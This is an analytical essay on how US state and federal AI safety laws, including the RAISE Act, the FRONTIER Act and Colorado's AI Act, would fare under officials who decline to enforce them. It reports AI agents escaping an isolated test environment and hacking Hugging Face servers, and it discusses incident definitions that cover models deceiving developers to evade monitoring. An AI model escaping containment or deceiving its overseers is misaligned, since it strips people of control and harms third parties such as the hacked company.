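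Attorney General Letitia James prepared for the start date by announcing the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit on November 17, 2026. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and help enforce state laws on chatbots and AI-generated intimate images, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). It will also lend technical expertise to other investigations in her office. In September, James had asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

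Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It draws on the California and New York laws and also requires developers to hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own safety policies. The yearly audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). An audit could give officials in any state evidence that they would struggle to collect themselves.

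A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer the New York law covers, whereas the TikTok law's maximum penalty could have bankrupted TikTok's hosts. To put significant pressure on a developer, state officials will have to rely on fines for repeated violations, bad publicity or other laws.

### What the states have done so far

The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect, so only California's SB 53 has been tested at all. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI rejected the accusation.

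A much more serious incident followed in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

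California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face hack. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, according to his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI noticed the attack only after Hugging Face told it, and that the company later admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

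The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. These older laws let Bonta ask for much more than a $1 million fine, and the unfair competition law also lets him rely on violations of other statutes. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. The Florida Attorney General's complaint, for example, rests partly on the state's law against deceptive trade practices. So a state can act without a special AI law. But Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A law that requires a developer to report incidents promptly would spare officials much of the struggle to get information, if the developer obeyed it.

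California has also defended its AI laws in court. Since January 2026, another state law has required developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. According to Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries before the state had enforced the law against anyone. Elon Musk's company xAI sued instead, arguing that the law violated its free speech rights and exposed its trade secrets. In March, a federal judge refused to block the law, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026), and xAI appealed.

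### The executive order of December 2025

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. A president cannot cancel state laws by executive order, although some news reports described this one as a ban. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, explains that Trump instead told federal officials to pressure the states and prepare the way for preemption. The Justice Department was to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws, and federal agencies were to look for grants they could withhold from states with such laws. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state ones.

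Bullock considers the task force's main legal theory weak. Courts have held that the Constitution, by giving Congress power over interstate commerce, also limits how far states can burden that commerce. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court indicated that a state law is generally safe unless it deliberately favors the state's own businesses, which the main AI safety laws do not do. Under an older test, courts can strike down a law if its burden on commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. A judge who struck down the RAISE Act on that ground would have to reject the New York legislature's opinion that the law makes people safer.

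Bullock thinks the threat to grants could influence states more. Congress had set aside $42.45 billion for broadband, and by one estimate more than $21 billion of it would not be needed to build networks. Trump told Commerce to withhold that remainder, as far as the law allowed, from states on its list. California and New York can afford to lose such money, but smaller rural states may not want to risk it. If the threat works, state enforcement will depend on a few large states.

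The administration was slow to carry out the order. Commerce's list was due on March 11, 2026, but the department had not released it by late April, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026). In June, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found no indication that the administration had sued a state or withheld money under the order. State legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before. The Justice Department had, however, joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado in April. Its announcement did not mention the task force, so the order's exact role in the decision is unclear.

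### Colorado's AI Act

In May 2024, Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. The law required developers and the businesses using these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Those businesses also had to assess the risks and tell people when a system was involved in a decision about them. It was due to take effect on February 1, 2026.

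Governor Jared Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser, both Democrats, had doubts about the act and warned that different rules in each state could hurt the technology industry. In August 2025, legislators could not agree on how to amend the act, so they postponed its start date to June 30, 2026. Polis then convened a working group, which proposed a much narrower law in March 2026.

On April 9, 2026, xAI sued to block the act, arguing that it compelled speech, was too vague, burdened interstate commerce and denied equal protection. On April 24, the Justice Department asked to join the case. It argued that the act would force companies to discriminate by holding them liable for unequal results, and that the act's exception for programs to increase diversity also allowed discrimination.

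That same day, Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to pause the case. In the motion, quoted in StateScoop's *Colorado attorney general to delay enforcing AI law after xAI lawsuit* (2026), he said he did "not intend to enforce" the act, or any replacement, until he had finished writing rules. He did not plan to write any until the legislative session ended. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil rights group, objected that the delay would leave people exposed to documented harms from AI.

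Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the agreement on April 27, 18 days after xAI sued. It gives xAI until 28 days after the final rules to ask for an injunction, and Weiser may not enforce the act or investigate violations until 14 days after the court decides that request. Lawyers disagree about whom this covers. Proskauer (2026), a law firm, told employers that the order stopped enforcement generally, whereas Cooper and colleagues describe a promise not to enforce the act against xAI. Weiser's statement in the motion was not limited to xAI.

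Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. Both houses passed it by May 9, and it became law on May 14. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and the detailed risk assessments, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026). Businesses must still tell people about the AI system, explain its role within 30 days of an unfavorable decision, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. For the first three years, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the attorney general must finish the rules by then. If the April agreement carries over to the new law, xAI could wait until late January to ask for an injunction, and enforcement might not begin for months after that.

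Weiser had better reasons for delaying enforcement than Trump did with TikTok. The act had not taken effect, legislators were considering a new version, and a judge approved the pause. But he announced that he would not enforce a replacement that nobody had yet introduced, and the delay would last until he finished his own rules. A state attorney general who disliked a law could postpone it for much longer in the same way.

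Colorado's legislature eventually replaced the act, so this is not a simple case of an official defeating a law. But it shows that state executives can also decline to enforce a law, for ordinary reasons such as pressure from business, doubts about the law or fear of a costly lawsuit. A different party in office might not have helped. Texas also left its biometric privacy law unused for two decades before it sued Meta. Having fifty state executives is useful because another may act when one does not, but only Colorado's attorney general could have enforced Colorado's law.

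### Objections to state enforcement

One objection is that states lack the experts and money to supervise frontier AI companies. In a November 2026 survey by an association of state technology officials, reported by StateScoop, 56% of respondents had no dedicated AI budget and 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge. The survey was mostly about how states manage AI in their own agencies, so it is only indirect evidence about attorneys general. But Bonta's difficulty in getting information from OpenAI suggests that even the largest state can struggle.

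States can reduce the problem by hiring specialists and sharing them. In 2025, Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, 2025). Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026) describes a bipartisan AI task force that an alliance of attorneys general formed in partnership with OpenAI and Microsoft. The companies can teach officials a lot, but depending on OpenAI for advice is awkward while at least nine states are suing it. Joint lawsuits like the one against Meta let small states share the cost, though most states will probably still follow a few well-staffed offices.

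Companies also complain about conflicting rules. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz want one national standard instead of fifty, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). So far, the main frontier laws are similar enough that a developer can usually obey them all by following the strictest. For instance, it could report an incident to both California and New York within 72 hours. Complying with every law becomes harder as more states write their own definitions, and impossible if one state requires what another prohibits. Letting states enforce a single federal law would avoid most of the conflict, although attorneys general could still interpret that law differently.

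Another objection is that one large state can end up governing the whole country. If a judge in San Francisco orders OpenAI to change how it tests models, the change will affect people in Ohio, who cannot vote for California's attorney general or legislators. *Ross* suggests that this is usually constitutional, but that does not make it fair. The objection is fairly weak against a duty to publish safety information, because other states can still make their own choices. It would be much stronger if California banned a model that other states wanted to use. Congress can step in if a state goes too far, and the attorneys general who opposed a federal block on state laws in 2025 argued that Congress should at least set national standards before blocking state laws.

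### How preemption changes the value of state enforcement

A president cannot override a state law merely by refusing to enforce a similar federal one. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the enforcement priorities of federal officials do not override state law. A federal statute can, however, even when nobody enforces it. Arizona, which considered federal immigration enforcement too weak, made it a state crime to violate federal registration requirements for immigrants. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Court struck that provision down because Congress had left no room for state rules on the subject.

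The Incident Act could therefore leave the public less protected than it would be with no federal law, depending on what Congress wrote about the states.

| What Congress writes | If the US attorney general refuses to sue | If Commerce defines "serious incident" very narrowly |
|---|---|---|
| State laws stay in force, but states cannot enforce the act | States can sue under their own laws | States can still sue under their own laws |
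| The act preempts state reporting laws, but states can enforce it | States can sue under the act | States have almost nothing to enforce |
| The act preempts state reporting laws, and only the US attorney general can enforce it | Nobody can sue for the penalty | Nobody can sue for most incidents |
| State laws stay in force, and states can enforce the act | States can sue under either | States can still sue under their own laws |

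If states gave up their own laws but could enforce the federal one, companies would have a single set of rules. This compromise would protect the public if an attorney general refused to sue, but not against a weak rule or a waiver, because either would change what the act required. A fixed definition of a serious incident that Commerce could not narrow would guard against a weak rule.

Congress could also make preemption conditional. State reporting laws could stay in force until Commerce issued its rule, and apply again if the president waived the federal duty. These conditions should depend on public events with definite dates. Developers and states could argue for years over a condition such as "inadequate" federal enforcement.

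## How federal AI bills would fare under a president who did not want them

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 is the main federal law so far on what companies must do about AI-generated material. Members of Congress have proposed several broader bills on frontier developers. A president who opposes such a bill can veto it, so the risk of nonenforcement usually comes from a successor or from a president who signed the bill reluctantly. For example, Biden signed the TikTok law, and Trump suspended enforcement of it.

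### The bills in December 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 23, they introduced a much shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

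In August, another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a House committee to take up the bill in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing models, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Senators made less progress. At the end of September, it was unclear whether they could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

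On December 4, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious proposals:

- Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act.
- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced on December 3, according to Targeted News Service.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. They had published an outline on November 19, in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three.

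None of these bills is law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and members will have to reintroduce any it has not passed by then.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Websites and apps that host users' posts must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Congress gave them a year to prepare, and the duty began on May 19, 2026, without any agency having to write a rule first.

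Only the Federal Trade Commission can enforce the platforms' duty, so neither victims nor state attorneys general can sue a platform under the act. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss any commissioner who votes to bring a case. To seek civil penalties, the commission generally has to offer the case to the Justice Department first, though it can sue on its own if the department does not act within 45 days.

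If the commission stopped enforcing the duty, states could still apply their own laws on intimate images, because the act has no clause preempting them. The neglect would also be fairly visible. Someone who asks a platform to remove an image can check two days later whether it is still there, and can complain to a journalist or a member of Congress. By contrast, if an AI developer failed to report an incident, few people outside the company would know.

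President Trump supported the act, so it has not yet faced an unwilling president.

### Which FRONTIER Act duties need no official

The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to "large" developers, which over the previous three years had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It places further duties on "very large" developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

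Several duties apply without an agency rule. Within one year of enactment, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework covering catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must explain how the company tests for such risks, decides whether to release a model, protects the model from theft and responds to incidents. The developer must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows the framework, and must publish the results with redactions. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. The maximum penalty for breaking these requirements is $1 million a day.

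Congress would also define a "critical safety incident" in the statute itself. The definition includes loss of control of a model, theft of the model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The Commerce Department could not delay this definition, although it could delay the one under the Incident Act.

But the duty to report most incidents depends on a new Commerce official, the under secretary for AI security. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident to the government "through the mechanism established" by the under secretary. If the under secretary never sets up that mechanism, a developer can argue that it has no lawful way to report. The only exception is an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which the developer must report to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. For other incidents, the sponsors could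 close the gap by having developers report to the Government Accountability Office until the mechanism exists.

### Three rules in 180 days

The under secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of rules, all after public comment. One would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Another would establish how to license independent verification organizations, private bodies that judge whether a very large developer's precautions are good enough. The third would define which changes to a model or framework are big enough to require a new publication.

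Even a willing official would probably miss these deadlines, as agencies usually do, and the July bill attaches no consequence to missing them.

Without the first set of rules, developers would still have to publish frameworks, but nothing would stop them from publishing poor ones. Bullock reports that xAI already complies with California's law by publishing a barebones framework that describes its practices in general terms.

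Missing the second deadline would do more damage. A very large developer would not have to hire a verification organization until a year after the under secretary licensed the first one able to take on the work. If the under secretary licensed none, that duty would never begin. A president could therefore keep the bill's most demanding check from taking effect without signing an order, certifying anything to Congress or writing to any company. A court might order the under secretary to issue the overdue licensing rules, but it would have much less basis for ordering the under secretary to grant a license, because the bill sets no deadline for doing so.

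### An under secretary created in one line

The under secretary would do nearly all of this work. The bill creates that position in a single entry in its list of definitions, which gives the title and specifies that the official "shall be appointed by the Secretary" of Commerce. The bill does not set a date for the appointment, establish an office, provide for staff or authorize money.

The other under secretaries at Commerce need the Senate's consent. Skipping that step would let a willing secretary fill the post in a day, but senators would lose the chance to question a nominee about enforcement. An unwilling secretary could leave the post empty. Anyone suing over the missing rules would then first have to persuade a judge that the secretary must either appoint someone or do the work.

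The Great American AI Act draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing Commerce Department office that tests AI models, and made it a separate regulator. It would also have let the center pay technical experts more than the usual federal scale. The July bill does not mention CAISI. The bill's only funding is a fee on large developers, which may cover only the cost of keeping a register of them.

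Congress would still have had to appropriate the $100 million, but an existing office with experienced staff would be easier to revive after four years of neglect than an under secretary's office that had never opened.

The register could accidentally create some pressure to open the office. Starting a year after enactment, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file and the fee paid. The under secretary decides the form of the statement and the size of the fee, so if the post stayed empty, a literal reading of the bill would make all work on large developers' frontier models illegal, much as the 1984 waste law threatened to ban all land disposal. Developers would then want the government to open the office. However, the penalty is only $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is trivial for a company that spends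 billions. A court would also probably excuse a developer that mailed the information to the department.

### State enforcement through an optional rule

The July bill lets state attorneys general sue for the same penalties as the US attorney general, which should be one of its best protections against an unwilling president. But a state can sue only if it has "opted in" under regulations that the under secretary would write. The bill says the under secretary "may" write them, so nobody could compel the under secretary to do so.

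A state could declare by letter that it had opted in and argue that Congress did not mean to make the state's power depend on an optional rule. The argument is reasonable, but the state would have to win it before it could start proving a violation. A short amendment letting states opt in by written notice would solve the problem.

The US attorney general could also obstruct a state that had opted in. If the attorney general sues over the same violations, the state's case stops, even if the state sued first. It can resume only if the federal case ends "without a binding resolution on the merits". An attorney general who wanted to protect a developer could therefore file a case, leave it inactive for a year and then settle it for a small sum. The courts would also have to decide whether such a settlement counted as a resolution on the merits. Congress could prevent this by letting the state's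 case continue unless a judge found the federal settlement adequate.

The bill does not let private individuals sue developers for breaching their duties under it. It also has no whistleblower section, although the June draft had a weak one.

### Power to loosen but not to tighten

The bill has no waiver clause, but the under secretary could achieve much the same result by changing who is covered. The bill lets the under secretary raise, but not lower, the computing power threshold that defines a frontier model and the revenue and spending thresholds that make a developer large or very large.

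The official would have to take public comments and set the level that best covers the companies whose work presents catastrophic risk, so a very high threshold could be challenged. Still, the power to raise the threshold is the reverse of what the 1984 waste law gave the EPA, which could make certain limits stricter but never looser. Raising the threshold might also be hard to undo. If one administration raised it tenfold, developers could argue that the next had no authority to lower it without a new law.

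Some increases in the computing threshold would be sensible, because computing gets cheaper and a fixed threshold could eventually cover companies that pose little risk. But new techniques can also make a model dangerous with less computing power, and under this bill only Congress could respond to that.

### State laws under the July bill

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits, or incident reporting. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets of this provision. A state could argue that the word "new" protects laws already in force, but a developer would cite the summary against that reading.

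This ban has no separate start date, so it would apply from enactment, a year before developers had to publish a federal framework. It also has no end date, and it would apply whether or not Commerce carried out its duties. If nobody set up the federal reporting mechanism, California's emergency services office could stop receiving reports, and no federal office would receive them instead.

| Question | TAKE IT DOWN Act's platform duties | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
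|---|---|---|
| Which duties apply without agency rules? | Removing images within 48 hours | Safety frameworks, yearly audits and reports on new models |
| Who can sue for penalties? | The Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department | The US attorney general and states that have opted in |
| What happens if officials miss a deadline? | They have none to miss | No automatic consequence, and independent verification may never begin |
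| Who can waive or narrow the duties? | Nobody | The under secretary, by raising the thresholds |
| What money does it provide? | None | A fee to run the register |
| What happens to state law? | It stays in force | States lose their laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting |

### What the revisions changed

The sponsors have changed the treatment of state law twice. In June, the Great American AI Act draft would have blocked, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. In *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, Public Citizen objected to giving up state authority in return for oversight by a federal government that had repeatedly failed to protect people. The July bill narrowed the block to the three areas that the federal rules would cover. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan,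 this won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the June draft. But the sponsors also dropped the three-year limit, which made the block permanent.

Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's later revision leaves stronger state laws in force, as do the MONITOR and SAFE bills, and they call this a remarkable shift. It is also the most useful change if a president does not want to enforce the federal law, because California and New York could keep enforcing their own laws without help from any federal official.

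Much would still depend on how the final wording treated state duties weaker than the federal ones. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while the July bill gave them 72 hours. If Congress preserved only stronger state laws, a developer might argue that California's reporting duty no longer applied.

The revised bill still relies on a regulator in the Commerce Department and on private verification organizations, and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan says they are still talking. He had long sought federal preemption, so the change that makes the bill better able to withstand non-enforcement may also make it harder to pass.

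### MONITOR and SAFE

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. If the government did not respond, the developer could not release the model, so an administration that opposed the law would have to approve every model to keep the law from blocking releases.

The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new abilities and require people to keep overseeing the research. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research.

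These are strong powers for a government that wants to use them, but a president could make most of them ineffective by sending no evaluators and setting weak standards. The liability clause would probably remain more effective. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and someone harmed could presumably sue without waiting for Commerce. Lawsuits would help after an accident but would not stop a dangerous release.

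Timing is another weakness. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If a president signed the act in July 2027, those measures would start in January 2029, the month in which the next president takes office. The TikTok law also took effect in the month a new president took office.

| Proposal | Main check on developers | Likely result if Commerce did nothing | State laws |
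|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Published frameworks and licensed auditors | Frameworks without licensed auditors | No state laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | Verification might never start | Stronger laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | No lawful releases, until companies forced a change | Stronger laws survive |
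| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators and safety standards | No evaluators or standards, but developers could be liable for harm | Stronger laws survive |

### Four years without enforcement

The July FRONTIER bill and the Great American AI Act draft would both require large developers to publish a safety framework. Suppose each becomes law and the administration then writes no rules, fills no posts and sues nobody for four years. For simplicity, assume the duty begins in month 12 under both. One developer publishes a two-page framework that mentions every required topic but explains none, while a competitor publishes nothing.

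If courts accepted the sponsors' reading of the FRONTIER bill, state laws on safety frameworks would stop applying at once, and no American law would require a framework until month 12. The rules on minimum quality would be overdue from month 6, and without them it would be hard to show after month 12 that the two-page framework was illegal. The competitor, however, would plainly be breaking the law. By month 48 it would face a maximum penalty of about $1.1 billion, at $1 million a day for three years. California might try to collect some of this, but it would first have to convince a judge that it could opt in without the missing rules.

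A new attorney general who took office in month 48 could sue for the whole amount, because the five-year limit for the first day's violation would not run out until month 72. Rebuilding the rest would take much longer. If the new administration took 511 days, the average for federal rulemakings, to write the licensing rules, it could not license a verification organization until about month 65. Very large developers would then have another year to hire one, which would take the process to month 77, in the third year of the new president's term.

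Under the Great American AI Act draft, the competitor would have less to fear from a later attorney general. The draft's penalty was $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and a court might count a missing framework as one violation. But the block on state laws would expire in month 36. Preempted state laws stay on the books unless a legislature repeals them, so California, New York and Illinois could resume enforcing theirs while the unwilling president was still in office. CAISI would still exist, though perhaps with little money and few staff.

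The FRONTIER bill would do more to punish the competitor eventually, but the older draft would probably get a framework published sooner. A bill that included the daily penalty and left state laws in force would be better than either, and Trahan's revision may come close if it keeps the July penalties.

### An eager president

A president can also use AI powers too aggressively. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking and computer security abilities. On June 12, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to prohibit the company from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class. Because an online service cannot easily check every user's nationality, the order forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from the public.

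A vulnerability prompted the order. Bullock takes no position on whether the department was right to be worried, but he objects to how it acted. Officials seemed to have been caught by surprise. They gave the company no due process and relied on legal powers that Congress had not designed for AI and that may have been inadequate. Companies also have few ways to challenge such decisions, because the 2018 export control law exempts most of them from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Bullock calls the result a de facto licensing regime.

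The administration that would not enforce the TikTok law was therefore willing to use a different law forcefully against an American developer. Some of the provisions that protect a statute from a reluctant president would give an eager one more power over particular companies. If an application counts as denied until the government approves it, a president can block a company's product by ignoring its application. If penalties grow every day and remain collectable for years, the attorney general can threaten one developer with a billion-dollar lawsuit and leave its competitor alone. Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the TAKE IT DOWN Act for himself too, saying that nobody was treated worse online. He may have been joking, but only officials he can dismiss decide which platforms to pursue under that act.

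The July FRONTIER bill contains a serious attempt to control this danger. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", but would have to follow a procedure:

- The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, unless the risk was too urgent.
- A provisional order would expire after 45 days at most. During that time the developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.
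- A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days, though the secretary could renew it by making new findings.
- The secretary would have to send each order to four congressional committees within three days.

This would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block any other attempt.

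This procedure would have protected Anthropic much better, but not completely. Courts could not review a provisional order until it became final, except on constitutional grounds. A secretary could therefore keep a model off the market for up to six weeks on weak evidence, long enough for a competitor to release its own. The secretary might also avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for the order. If Commerce said it was controlling exports of a hacking tool, and did not claim that the model could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, the limit might not apply.

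The same limit could be a disadvantage under a reluctant president. If the secretary refused to stop a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, no other federal agency could stop it on those grounds. A verification organization that found such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary would not have to respond. Congress could at least require a written answer within a few days, with copies to the same four committees. The secretary would still make the decision but would find it harder to ignore a warning quietly.

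### Whether to enact a framework now

Bullock argued in July that Congress should pass a federal framework even if the first administration in charge of it ran it badly. He reasoned that AI could have very serious effects on national security within ten years, and possibly within two. Dealing with those effects may require complex regulation, which only the federal government has the money, expertise and constitutional authority to carry out. Building an agency that can do this takes years, so he thought Congress should start before an emergency.

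He recognized that Commerce might not make the work a priority, since Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. But a law would give officials proper powers if they later changed their minds. Recent events support him on this point, because they show that officials can change their minds much faster than Congress can write a statute. The administration spent months dismissing national security risks from AI, then imposed the Fable order soon after Mythos appeared. Hashim and colleagues report that by December, a White House group called the SI Force was giving frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

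Bullock nevertheless opposed the Great American AI Act as drafted, because it would preempt too much state law. The bill used the phrase "specifically regulating", which had not appeared in any earlier federal preemption statute, and he expected courts to apply it to more than the three state laws on frontier safety. He would have accepted a narrower exchange in which federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting replaced state rules on the same subjects.

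The July bill proposed something close to that exchange, but without much of what made it worthwhile. Bullock's main reason for acting early was to build an expert agency, and the bill included no agency, no hiring powers and almost no money. It would have removed working state laws in return for an office that a reluctant secretary could leave empty. It also allowed thresholds to be raised but not lowered, so a later administration might be unable to reverse the damage from a badly run framework. This weakens the argument that such a framework does little lasting harm.

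The opposing view is that no wording can make up for a lack of political support. The TikTok law is the best evidence for it, since Congress did almost nothing when Trump suspended a ban that large majorities had passed. An agency's capacity also depends on continuing support. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), discussing a different proposal, says a federal check on new models would be only as binding as CAISI's capacity allowed. It also says that with roughly five frontier companies to assess, the government might do the work faster and more independently than private assessors. But Congress would have to fund that work every year, and a president would have to let the staff do it.

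This view is persuasive when a hostile president controls every enforcer. It is a weaker argument against careful drafting, because a law's wording determines whose support it needs. The July FRONTIER bill, for example, needed a willing commerce secretary to start its strongest check, and perhaps to allow any state to sue.

Whether to pass an imperfect framework now therefore depends mainly on whether it leaves state laws in force. If it does, the public loses little when a president ignores the federal law, and a later government already has a law it can enforce or amend.
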